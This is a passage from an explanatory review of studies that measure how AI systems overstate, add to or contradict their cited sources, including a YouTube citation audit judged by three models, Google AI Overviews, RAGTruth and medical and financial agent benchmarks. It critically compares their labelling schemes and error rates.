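The two other systems, both open-source, scored between Opus 5.5 and Gemini. These figures are shares of selected conclusions, which are more open to exaggeration than ordinary factual statements, so they are not error rates for whole reports. The judge may also be too strict. A human annotator gave a score of 3 or higher to only 62% of the sampled claims that the judge had scored that high. Even allowing generously for that, overstatement clearly persists in newer models.

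Singha Roy and colleagues also found that instructions could help. When they told Sonnet 5 to match its claims to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed claims fell from 61% to 44%. Unlike the earlier accuracy prompt, which failed, these instructions specifically addressed the strength of claims. Also giving the model the full text of the documents cut the share to 25%. In its original reports, Sonnet 5 had opened only 2% of the pages it cited and otherwise relied on search results, which may omit a study's limitations.

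### Questions about news and legal documents

Hagar and colleagues tested a task closer to journalism. They assembled 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. In July and August 2025, they put five questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. Each tool received 10, 100 or all 300 documents, except that ChatGPT could not accept 300.

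This produced 40 responses, of which 12 (30%) contained at least one error. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The paper is inconsistent about whether ChatGPT gave 10 responses and Gemini 15 or the reverse, but ChatGPT was missing a condition, which implies that it gave 10. With so few responses, one more or one fewer with an error would change a tool's rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

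Most of the errors were unsupported interpretation, which took two main forms. The first was what Hagar and colleagues call "attribution drift", in which a tool presented someone's opinion as a fact, as with the senator's view of TikTok. Sometimes the tool kept a phrase such as "is seen as" but didn't specify who saw it that way. The second was made-up descriptions of the documents, for example that an article was "written for a general audience". Few of the errors were invented names or numbers, although several involved made-up quotations.

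Only attribution drift counts as overstatement under the repair test, because naming the speaker corrects the claim. The remark about a general audience has to be deleted, so it is an unsupported addition, though it is less specific than a date or figure. Hagar and colleagues' results suggest that invented specifics don't dominate every task. However, they don't report separate totals for the two forms, so the results don't establish that overstatement was the most common error in this one. One author labelled all the responses, so the study also doesn't measure whether a second person would have distinguished fair interpretation from error in the same way.

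## How one audit assigned the labels

Hagar and colleagues found few invented names or numbers in answers about the TikTok ban. A much larger study, *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026), reached a different conclusion after comparing 11,943 claims from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the YouTube videos it cited for them. The researchers concluded that claims not supported by the cited video usually added a precise detail or exaggerated the video's content, and seldom contradicted it outright. How far this holds depends on which AI judge assigned the labels and how the judges' instructions defined them.

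### From questions to verdicts

The researchers collected Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to medical, economic and general questions. They extracted each claim for which an answer cited a video and paired it with that video, producing 7,084 Medical pairs, 4,080 General pairs and 779 Economic pairs. Google has since replaced the model, so the error rates describe an older system.

For each video, the judges had a transcript made with the speech-recognition program Whisper, the title, the description and the upload date. They could not see the images. If the sources disagreed, the instructions gave the transcript priority over the description and the description priority over the title. The researchers also tried instructions without this ranking and report consistent results.

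Three models from different companies served as judges: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. All three worked from the same instructions. Each judge received one claim at a time, together with the full answer it came from, so that it could work out what a word like "this" or "it" referred to. It then returned four lines:

- a yes or no, with a label
- the source that mattered most to the decision
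- a one-sentence reason
- a comparison of the source's wording with the claim's

The judges also had to ignore conversational phrases such as "he mentions" and check the fact that remained. This makes claims easier to compare with a transcript but, like the first step of Haan's citation checker, it removes attribution. A careful report of someone's opinion could therefore look like an overstatement. Another rule reduces this risk by allowing judges to accept a claim that accurately summarises a prediction in the video.

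### The seven labels

The judges had to choose exactly one label for each claim. The table paraphrases their instructions.

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Supported | The video's text states or logically implies the claim, or the claim summarises it fairly |
| Contradicted | The text explicitly conflicts with the claim |
| Overstated | The claim has a basis in the text but exaggerates its scope or certainty, for example by changing "some" to "all", dropping a caveat or presenting a hypothesis as proven |
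| Unverifiable | The claim includes a specific detail, such as a number, colour or name, that appears nowhere in the text |
| Understated | The claim plays down the impact, urgency or certainty of the text |
| Temporal mismatch | The claim places the video's content in a period after the upload date |
| Emotion distortion | The claim misses sarcasm or irony |

Ordinary inferences count as support. If a video describes someone walking in the woods, a claim that the person went hiking is supported. But if the answer is about an iPhone 15 and the video's text mentions only a phone, the claim is unverifiable.

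The instructions define "unverifiable" in two ways that don't quite match. The definition in the table requires a specific detail that is missing from the text. Under a separate rule, the judge uses the label whenever the text neither mentions nor implies the subject or the fact. Suppose an answer claims that a teaching method is popular with parents, and the video never mentions parents. The claim contains no number, colour or name, so it doesn't meet the table's definition, but it falls under the separate rule. No other label fits, so a judge would presumably choose "unverifiable".

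The researchers interpret this label as a sign of "specificity hallucination", meaning that the model added precise details that the video lacks. The instructions partly build in that interpretation because they give judges no label for vague additions, so any vague addition that a judge rejects as unverifiable counts as a specific one.

The instructions also don't give "overstated" or "unverifiable" priority over the other, so a claim that fits both, like the earlier example "The drug reduces migraine days by 38%", could get either label.

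### What each judge found

The judges disagreed widely about how many claims failed. GPT-5.2 rejected between 12.2% and 18.7% of claims, depending on the domain. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 3.8% to 6.0%, and Grok 4.1 Fast rejected 3.7% to 6.5%. The highest estimated error rate is about five times the lowest.

The judges also chose different labels for the claims they rejected. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok labelled 58% to 82% of them "unverifiable". GPT-5.2 labelled 60% to 66% "overstated" and 24% to 30% "unverifiable". Contradictions were a minority for every judge in every domain, from 4.1% of the Medical claims GPT-5.2 rejected to 18.9% of the General claims Gemini 3 Flash rejected.

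Each percentage is a share of the claims that judge rejected, and those totals are very different, so GPT-5.2's lower percentage doesn't mean it found far fewer unverifiable details than the other two. Multiplying each share by the judge's overall error rate gives a share of all claims. For example, GPT-5.2 rejected 18.7% of the General claims and labelled 30.3% of those "unverifiable", which is about 5.7% of all General claims (0.187 × 0.303). The next table does this for all 4,080 General claims.

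| Label | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | 4.2% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Overstated | 0.4% | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| Contradicted | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Other errors | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| All unsupported claims | 6.0% | 6.5% | 18.7% |

GPT-5.2 labelled slightly more claims "unverifiable" than the others. It differed from them mainly in finding far more overstatements. Overstatement accounts for about 10.9 of the 12.7 percentage points between its error rate and Gemini 3 Flash's.

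The pattern is even clearer in the Economic domain. The published percentages imply that Gemini 3 Flash labelled about 25 of the 779 claims "unverifiable", Grok 27 and GPT-5.2 23. For "overstated", the counts are about 3, 7 and 62. The judges therefore produced nearly the same number of unverifiable details and wildly different numbers of exaggerations. (Similar totals don't mean that they picked the same claims.)

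Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute the gap to GPT-5.2's stricter criteria for overstatement. The written criteria were identical, so the model must have applied them more strictly. The instructions don't specify how much exaggeration is too much, and they require the judge to accept a claim that captures the gist of a video. A strict judge can therefore reject a slightly exaggerated claim for losing a caveat when a lenient judge would accept it as a fair summary. There is less room for such leniency when a claim includes an invented date.

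The paper reports 87.7% agreement between the judges on whether a claim was supported, but much of that could be chance. If Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 had rejected General claims at random, at their actual rates, they would still have agreed on about 77.5% of them.

### Claims that divided the judges

The paper prints several failed claims with the wording of the video and each judge's label. Five of them appear here in shortened form.

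| Claim | Video | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 40% of retinoblastoma cases come from an RB1 mutation passed down from a parent | A faulty gene causes about 40% of cases and can be inherited or acquired | Overstated | Unverifiable | Overstated |
| About 14% have the autism subtype with developmental delays | About 19% do | "Unsupported" | Unverifiable | Overstated |
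| In nail-patella syndrome, the nail changes become less severe with each finger | They become less frequent with each finger | Overstated | Supported | Unverifiable |
| Turkmenistan's government drew accusations of authoritarianism from the West | Tajikistan's did | Contradicted | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
| Jack Smith was Sabeer Bhatia's colleague at Apple before Firepower Systems | Bhatia met Smith at Firepower, after Apple | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |

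Retinoblastoma is a cancer of the eye. "Overstated" is a reasonable label for the claim about it, because the video allows for both inherited and acquired mutations and the claim mentions only inherited ones. Changing "passed down" to "sometimes passed down" would fix the claim. Grok's label, "unverifiable", is also defensible, since the quoted part of the transcript refers to a faulty gene without naming RB1, which makes the name a missing specific under the phone rule. "Contradicted" is arguable too, because if some of the 40% acquired the mutation, fewer than 40% inherited it. But "about 40%" might still be right if the acquired share were tiny, and the video doesn't give that share.

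Medical sources show that the claim is false and by how much. *Genetics in ophthalmology* also puts the hereditary form at 40% of cases, but "hereditary" here means only that the patient has the mutation in every cell and could pass it on. In many of these patients the mutation is new. According to *The Role of Intraarterial Chemotherapy in the Management of Retinoblastoma*, only a quarter of hereditary cases run in the family. A quarter of 40% is 10%, so the claim exaggerates the proportion of inherited cases about fourfold, which a reader could not learn from the label "overstated" or "unverifiable".

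The autism claim is simpler, and all three judges seem to have mislabelled it. The claim and the video give different values for the same quantity, which is a contradiction under the audit's rules. Gemini 3 Flash found the conflict, explaining that the video gives the four subtypes as 37%, 19%, 34% and 10%, but the label printed for it is "unsupported", which is not one of the audit's seven labels. Grok's "unverifiable" would be right only if the video gave no figure. GPT-5.2's "overstated" fits even less well, because the claim's 14% is lower than the video's 19%.

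The video's figure matches the research behind it. Litman, Sauerwald and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism reveals underlying genetic programs*, placed 1,002 of 5,392 autistic people (18.6%) in the group with developmental delays, and none of their four groups was close to 14%. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello present the claim as a made-up number. It may well be, but a made-up number can also contradict the source.

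The nail claim received three different labels. The video says the changes become less *frequent* from the thumb to the other fingers, while the claim is that they become less *severe*. The difference is easy to miss, and Grok apparently missed it when it labelled the claim "supported". Gemini 3 Flash caught it but labelled the claim an overstatement, though a change in severity is no stronger or broader than a change in frequency. GPT-5.2's "unverifiable" fits best because the quoted passage doesn't mention severity. The claim is still broadly true, since the nail changes do tend to become milder towards the little finger. It contains no number, date or name, so this "unverifiable" label doesn't indicate an added detail of that kind.

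The claim about Turkmenistan attributes to one country a fact about another. On a strict reading, GPT-5.2's label of "unverifiable" is correct, because the West could have accused both countries and the video doesn't rule that out. But Gemini 3 Flash and Grok were right to notice that the answer had misread the video. "Unverifiable" suggests that the model added something from elsewhere, when it more likely confused two countries in the same video.

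Only the claim about the founders of Hotmail got the same label from every judge, and it may be true. Stanford Magazine's *What's the Big Idea?* (1999), a profile of Bhatia, describes both men taking jobs at Apple and Bhatia stopping by Smith's cubicle every morning to talk about starting a company. If the profile is right, the answer contradicted its cited video because the video was wrong. The citation still didn't support the claim, and the audit was meant to measure whether citations support claims.

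These examples show that a judge can label a contradiction "unverifiable" or "overstated", but they don't show how often judges confuse the labels, because the researchers chose them to illustrate failures. If many contradictions were mislabelled this way, the finding that contradictions are rare could be wrong. In the General domain, contradictions would be as common as unverifiable claims only if 35% to 41% of the claims labelled "unverifiable", depending on the judge, were really contradictions. That would be a lot of mislabelling, so the low rank of contradictions is probably correct. The order of the other two labels is less reliable because it changes with the judge.

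### Whether missing specifics predict failure

The audit also compared supported and unsupported claims on properties a program can measure. If added specifics were the main problem, claims with numbers and names that don't appear in the video's text should be unsupported more often.

To test this and other possible patterns, the researchers ran nine logistic regressions, one for each combination of judge and domain. If P is the probability that a judge rejects a claim, the model is

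log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is a property of the claim or video and each β is the weight that best fits the data. P / (1 − P) is the odds of rejection. Raising x₁ by 1 multiplies the odds by e to the power β₁, so a negative weight means that claims with more of the property fail less often.

Three of the properties measure exact matches with the transcript, title and description:

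- *noun overlap*, the share of the claim's noun phrases that appear there
- *entity precision*, the share of its named people, organisations, places and so on that appear there
- *numeric precision*, the share of its numbers that appear there

Three other properties measure how close the claim is in meaning to the title, the description and the transcript. A program converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, giving higher scores to closer meanings. It splits the transcript into overlapping windows of 300 words, compares the claim with each and keeps the highest score. The last two properties are the claim's length in words and the video's duration on a logarithmic scale.

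Unmatched numbers hardly predicted failure. The weight for numeric precision was not significant at the 5% level in any of the nine regressions, and it came close only for Grok's Economic claims. This was true even for Gemini 3 Flash and Grok, which labelled most of their errors "unverifiable". Added percentages and quantities therefore don't seem to explain most of the failures.

However, the test was weak. A claim without any numbers scored 1.0, the same as a claim whose numbers all matched. Exact matching would also find "14" inside "2014" and miss "40%" if the transcript had "forty percent". The program didn't count dates, though the researchers mention exact dates as a typical added detail. So the audit's own measure of invented numbers gives the headline little support, but the result doesn't show that invented numbers are harmless or rare.

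In the General and Economic domains, the odds of rejection were 1.6 to 3 times as high for a claim with no matching names as for an otherwise similar claim whose names all matched. No such effect appeared in the Medical domain, where 79.2% of claims had no named entities.

Rejection was most strongly associated with the claim's overall wording and meaning. Other properties being equal, the odds of rejection were about 5 to 21 times as high for a claim with no matching noun phrases as for one whose noun phrases all matched. Each 0.1 increase in similarity to the transcript lowered the odds by 19% to 69%. Both effects were significant in all nine regressions. Similarity to the video's title had only weak and inconsistent effects, so a claim that fits the title may still be rejected.

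Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello call transcript similarity the strongest factor because it has the largest weights, but weights for different properties aren't directly comparable. Noun overlap can range from 0 to 1, whereas similarity scores for texts on related subjects usually vary much less, so a difference of 1 in similarity is unrealistic. Comparing the effect of a typical difference in each property would be fairer.

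Longer claims also failed more often. Ten extra words raised the odds of rejection by 32% to 127%. Video duration made no significant difference in these regressions.

The researchers suggest that Gemini adds details from its parametric knowledge, and low overlap with the transcript is consistent with that. But Gemini may also have cited the wrong video. The transcript of a video about something else will share few nouns with the claim, and the judge will find no mention of the fact and choose "unverifiable". The claim could still be general, and could come from a different video that Gemini did read. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello acknowledge that they can't distinguish a badly chosen video from a badly written claim. Heavy paraphrase is another possible cause, because judges may sometimes fail to recognise support that is worded differently.

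The properties explain little of the variation. The regressions had pseudo-R² values from 0.05 to 0.20, where 0 means that the properties add nothing to the fit. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and warn against using it to predict which claims will fail.

To test the headline directly, one could count how many of the claims labelled "unverifiable" contain a number, date or name missing from the source. The published results don't include that count, but the released data would allow it, since they contain every judge's reason and its comparison of the claim with the source.

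### What the human check covered

Two people labelled 203 claims. Both labelled 49 of them, and only one person labelled each of the other 154. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello report that on 49 flagged claims, the labels from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 closely matched the human consensus, and that no judge raised more than two false alarms.

A false alarm is a claim that the judge rejected although people found it supported. The reported check therefore covers only whether a claim was supported, not which error label it received. For example, all three judges were right to reject the autism claim, so it would count as a success for each of them, even though none labelled it a contradiction. The check gives some reason to trust that rejected claims lack support, but almost none to trust the split between "unverifiable" and "overstated".

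The check of 49 claims also can't establish which judge's error rate is closest to the truth. If many of the claims had been rejected only by GPT-5.2, the small number of false alarms would suggest that the other judges missed real overstatements. If several judges had rejected most of them, the check would provide little evidence about the claims that only GPT-5.2 rejected. A sample of flagged claims also excludes any errors that every judge missed.

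Leniency by Gemini 3 Flash towards a model from its own family is unlikely to be the main explanation for the results. Grok comes from a different company, and its error rates and labels were similar.

### Checking again with the video

Judges that read only text will reject a claim if its evidence appears only on the screen. For example, a medical lecturer might show a percentage on a slide without reading it aloud. An answer that repeats the percentage is accurate, but a judge with only the transcript should label it "unverifiable". This limitation therefore affects the audit's main category more than the others.

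To estimate its effect, the researchers drew 1,028 pairs of claim and video, half of them labeled supported and half unsupported in the original audit. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the video as well as the text and had it judge the claims again. Of the 997 pairs that remained after technical errors, it labeled 624 (62.6%) as supported, compared with the 50% built into the sample.

That is a net gain of about 125 supported claims, equal to roughly a quarter of the number originally labeled unsupported. Most of the unsupported claims remained so, which means missing pictures don't explain the bulk of the errors. The researchers caution that the sample was not random and that its rates don't apply to all claims.

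Some of the gain may also have come from the judge rather than the pictures. Gemini 3 Flash is much more lenient than GPT-5.2, so if GPT-5.2's verdicts helped decide which claims counted as unsupported, Gemini 3 Flash might have accepted some of them from the text alone. Even the same model can give different verdicts on a borderline claim in two runs. Gemini 3 Flash cited visual evidence in about 160 of its 997 decisions (16.0%), which is enough to account for the whole gain, but some of those decisions may have concerned claims that the text already supported. Running Gemini 3 Flash on the same pairs again without the video would separate the effect of the pictures from that of the judge.

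## How common each kind of error is

In the YouTube audit, whether added details or overstatements were more common depended on the judge. Other studies have counted errors in search summaries, financial memos, medical answers and clinical notes. Most measure whether the evidence contains a claim at all. They seldom record whether a claim missing from the evidence was precise, and few have a label for overstatement.

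### Claims missing from the cited pages

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* has the largest sample. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers entered 55,393 trending searches into Google, and 7,583 of them produced an AI-written overview. Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited. It gave each of 98,020 claims one of five labels.

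| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports it | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page gives 2023) | 1,367 | 1.4% |
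| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a page describes a flyby) | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | 6,840 | 7.0% |

The researchers count "clear" and "vague" claims as consistent with the sources, which leaves 11.0% of claims inconsistent. Missing claims make up 63.2% of the inconsistent ones and outnumber contradictions 2.6 to one.

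Some of the "vague" claims are also errors, since the overview may have added a detail or exaggerated when a page supports its claim only in "less specific terms". In the Oscars example, the pages gave the ceremony's typical length and an end time for 2025 but not for 2026, so the 2026 end time is an added detail, though perhaps a sensible guess. Counting every vague claim as a failure raises the failure rate to 15.4%. Missing claims are still the largest group, at 45.3% of failures, followed by vague claims at 28.3%, contradictions at 17.3% and conflicting sources at 9.1%. Overstatements would outnumber contradictions if more than about 61% of the vague claims were overstatements.

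The researchers checked both steps by hand. Few of the extracted claims were faulty, but Grok missed about a sixth of the facts. It missed at least one fact in 62 of the 100 sampled overviews. For the second step, two annotators relabelled 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98, including all 60 verdicts of "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted". The other two, one "clear" and one "vague", were too generous. One error in 20 is a very uncertain estimate, but if 5% of all the "clear" verdicts were too generous, more than 4,100 claims would have the wrong label, nearly as many as in the whole "vague" category. A mildly exaggerated claim seems especially likely to be wrongly labelled "clear", so the audit may undercount overstatements.

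The study may also overcount missing claims, because the researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites. Of the missing claims, 61.8% came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all these claims, only about 2,600 missing claims would remain, almost exactly the number of contradictions. The true figure is probably well above that, but the 2.6-to-one ratio of missing claims to contradictions is less reliable than one would expect from the sample size. Google also draws weather forecasts and school closures from live feeds, and the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. Only 48.2% of claims in the Climate category passed, compared with 94.8% in Health.

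### Differences between tasks

The balance between additions and contradictions also depends on what the model has to write. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, had six models from 2023 perform the same 2,965 tasks, which produced 17,790 responses. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from structured data and customer reviews. Human annotators then marked the unsupported words and chose one of four types:

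- *evident conflict*, such as a wrong number or name
- *subtle conflict*, where a changed term alters the meaning or severity
- *evident baseless information*, such as a made-up detail
- *subtle baseless information*, such as an inferred opinion or sentiment

Two people labelled each response. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of marked spans, and a third person reviewed cases where they differed considerably. At least one hallucination appeared in 43.1% of responses, with rates ranging from 13.5% for GPT-3.5 to 65.9% for Mistral 7B. The two OpenAI models produced only 7% of the marked spans, so the proportions of each error type mainly reflect errors by Mistral 7B and Llama 2.

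Niu and colleagues report that baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) gives the number of characters of each type for two of the tasks. These totals seem to cover only the 1,800 responses in its test set, not the whole collection.

| Type | Answers to questions | News summaries |
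|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | 2,349 | 5,812 |
| Subtle conflict | 0 | 339 |
| Evident baseless information | 23,441 | 10,820 |
| Subtle baseless information | 5,545 | 1,020 |
| Share that is baseless | 92.5% | 65.8% |

Counting characters inflates the share of additions, because an invented sentence may have a hundred characters and a wrong year has at most four. Additions would probably lead by less if each error counted once. But the difference between the tasks is large, probably because a summary restates many facts from its source and can get any of them wrong, while a model answering from passages with little information is more likely to fill the gaps with unsupported details.

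RAGTruth has no label for overstatement. Changing "may" to "does" could count as a subtle conflict, because it alters the meaning, or as subtle baseless information, because the source doesn't establish the stronger claim.

Two labelling rules enlarge the baseless category. First, annotators had to mark details missing from the source even if they might be true, such as the name of a local police officer. Niu and colleagues justify this rule by noting that models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date. Other researchers can exclude details that might be true by using the "implicit true" mark mentioned earlier. Second, models often read an empty field in the business data as "no", and annotators labelled the resulting claims as evident baseless information, with a mark of their own. That label is right, for the reason given earlier. This second rule doesn't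 affect the character counts above, which leave out the business descriptions.

### Partial support

In some studies, the largest group of imperfect claims is neither missing from the sources nor contradicted by them. For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), Luo, Gong and colleagues had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 companies over 12 quarters. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash. They could use only official documents for the quarter, such as the company's earnings release, and were told not to include unsupported figures. A rule-based program then compared the memos' 77,272 claims with the same documents.

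| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 33,878 | 43.8% |
| Partially verified | 27,014 | 35.0% |
| Not applicable (opinions, disclaimers) | 9,576 | 12.4% |
| Unverified | 5,741 | 7.4% |
| Refuted | 1,063 | 1.4% |

Partially verified claims are nearly five times as common as unverified ones, which outnumber refuted ones by more than five to one. The 35.0% of claims that were partially verified can't be read as a rate of overstatement, because a claim could receive that label when the program matched some of its figures and not others. The paper prints the labels for one memo, about Home Depot, and at least 6 of its 11 partially verified claims received the label for this reason. For example, the program matched only one of the two figures in "Building Materials sales were $52.8 billion, up 0.2%". The other figure could be invented, or the program could have failed to find it.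 The program was also inconsistent, refuting the memo's figure for sales per square foot in two sentences but partially verifying the table row that repeated it.

Human reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 "refuted" labels, so most of the contradictions are real. The paper reports no completed check of the other labels. Refuted claims were rare, but 39.7% of the memos had at least one. Codex, the GPT-5.5 agent, made 63 claims per memo, and 1.77% of them were refuted. If these errors had been independent, about 68% of its memos would have had at least one. The actual figure was 36.9%, because the errors clustered in certain memos.

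Partial support was also the largest category in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of research agents on unsolved biomedical questions. Among 4,649 citations to works that exist, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Partial support accounts for about three-quarters of the citations that didn't fully support the claim. This category may include both claims that exaggerate the paper and claims that add a detail to it, with no separate count for each.

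### Missing from which evidence?

Research agents read many documents before they write, so a claim may be missing from the text the judge checks it against but present in something else the agent read. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) based questions on systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses the evidence on medical treatments. They asked a range of AI systems up to 268 questions each, split the answers into single facts, and compared each fact with the matching Cochrane review.

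| System | Supported | Not supported | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians | 59.8% | 37.2% | 3.0% |
| Google AI Overview | 52.4% | 42.1% | 5.5% |
| Google AI Mode | 46.8% | 46.9% | 6.2% |
| o3-deep-research | 60.9% | 35.5% | 3.6% |
| o3-deep-research, with the Cochrane reviews blocked | 45.0% | 48.7% | 6.3% |

Unsupported facts outnumbered contradicted ones in all 22 combinations of system and setting, by between 6 and 16 to one. But "not supported" means only that one review doesn't support the fact, so an accurate report of a newer trial would get the same label as an invented trial. The choice of evidence probably explains much of the gap between the two studies of Google's overviews, where 7.0% of claims were missing from the cited pages and 42.1% were missing from a single review. The questions also differed, but health had the fewest failures of any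 category in the search audit.

Jung and colleagues have no label for overstatement, but they found it when they read 20 of the agents' logs. In 18 of the logs, the agent went wrong when it combined the evidence. Agents turned "insufficient" evidence into claims that a treatment works, sometimes after retrieving the review that called the evidence insufficient. They also reported precise effect sizes that weren't in any source they had retrieved. The researchers don't count these two errors separately. In another example, Gemini 3 Pro cited "high-quality evidence" that a diet prevents heart disease, but Cochrane rated the certainty of that evidence as low to very low. The claim overstates the diet's benefits, but a judge could reasonably mark the statement about quality as contradicted.

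Newer models still make these errors. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest factual precision of seven recent models, at 0.440. This score is the share of supported facts multiplied by the share that the review doesn't contradict. Calculated from the figures in the table, the score for o3-deep-research with the reviews blocked is about 0.42, though on different questions.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026) tests 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model search and calculate, on 230 real requests for financial analysis. A judge checks whether each claim appears in the material the agent retrieved or calculated, then whether it is true, using outside evidence if necessary. A claim counts as a hallucination only if it is missing from that material and the evidence refutes it. Depending on the combination, between 42.7% and 91.5% of the missing claims were true.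 Nearly all the added material in Maynez and colleagues' news summaries was wrong, so a missing claim is a much weaker sign of falsehood in these financial analyses. The harness explained more of the variation in the rate of true but missing claims than the model did (28.6% against 8.8%).

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that checking claims against only the beginning of a cited passage inflates the share of claims judged unsupported severalfold. Rates based on short extracts are therefore not comparable with those based on full documents.

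### Clinical notes

Studies of clinical notes usually compare hallucinations with omissions, which are facts that the note leaves out. In the Google audit, "omitted" has almost the opposite meaning. It describes a claim that appears in the overview but not in its sources.

Hallucinations and omissions both appear to be fairly rare when researchers count them by the sentence. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists two studies that also found more omissions than hallucinations. Grolleau and colleagues (2026) found hallucinations in 2 of 100 summaries by Gemini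 2.5 Pro and omissions in 25. In 50 notes by a model based on Llama 3, Song and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind VeriScore, found six omissions and one invented statement, which described procedures that had never taken place.

These totals don't show how often a note contradicts the consultation, adds to it or exaggerates it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot that asked physicians to look for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias in notes that an AI system had drafted by listening to appointments. None of these labels specifically covers changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia". The change could count as a hallucination, because the diagnosis is too firm, or as an omission, because the note leaves out "possible".

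### Answers without a source

Contradictions are the most common error when the model receives no source and experts judge its answers against the best available references. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a small Arabic model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, answered 4,000 questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. Experts marked 2,419 errors in 1,789 of the answers. Of these, 58.9% were factual contradictions, 27.4% were "context inconsistencies" and 11.1% were fabrications. The rest were faulty reasoning or unusable answers.

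"Context inconsistency" is a slightly confusing name, since the model had no text to be consistent with. The category covers unsupported claims, wrong citations, misattributed statements and "over-specific additions", which are details more precise than the verified evidence allows. The paper doesn't count these subtypes separately, but even if every context inconsistency and fabrication were an added claim, added claims would make up only 38.5% of the errors.

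The mix of errors also varies by subject. Contradictions made up 92.6% of errors in science and 79.8% in history, but context inconsistencies made up 60.9% of errors in Islamic knowledge, where answers often cite verses and scholars. Geography had the highest share of fabrications, at 28.7%.

One question asks which chapter of the Quran has two verses where the reader should prostrate. The model names the right chapter but gives verses 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77. Since the experts had the correct verse, "29" is a contradiction. If they had checked the answer against a passage that named only the chapter, "29" would have been an unverifiable specific. Mishra and colleagues' annotators, who could search the web, also found mostly contradictions.

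### The label schemes side by side

The next table matches the categories as far as their definitions allow. Percentages are shares of all claims unless the table gives another unit, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

| Study | Missing from the evidence | Contradicted | Label for overstatement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube audit, General claims, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 4.2% | 1.1% | Yes: 0.4% |
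| YouTube audit, General claims, judged by GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 1.7% | Yes: 11.3% |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | 7.0% | 2.7%, plus 1.4% with conflicting sources | No; "vague" (4.4%) may include some |
| Luo and colleagues | 7.4% | 1.4% | No; "partially verified" (35.0%) may include some |
| Jung and colleagues, OpenEvidence | 37.2% | 3.0% | No |
| Niu and colleagues, answers and news summaries | 82.8% of hallucinated characters | 17.2% of hallucinated characters | No |
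| *OpenBioRQ* | 15.9% of citations (wrong paper) | No separate label | No; "partial" (46.7%) may include some |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | At most 38.5% of errors | 58.9% of errors | No |

Additions are more common than contradictions in every study here that counts both and compares answers with a particular set of documents. This holds for older and newer models, and for human and AI labellers. The pattern is consistent enough to trust, though the size of the gap varies with the task and the choice of evidence.

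It is much less certain that additions also outnumber overstatements. Only the YouTube audit has a separate label for overstatement, and its judges disagreed about which of the two errors was more common. Overstatements in the other studies must fall under the labels for supported, partially supported, missing or contradicted claims. The results of Hagar and colleagues and of Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that overstatement may well be the most common error in work that condenses arguments or findings, but neither study counted all three types of error.

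Contradictions are the most common error when claims are checked against everything an expert or a web search can find, because a false addition then usually conflicts with some of that evidence. Fan and colleagues' results on legal questions don't show whether contradictions or additions are more common, because their judge doesn't label the two separately.

### Missing details and precise details

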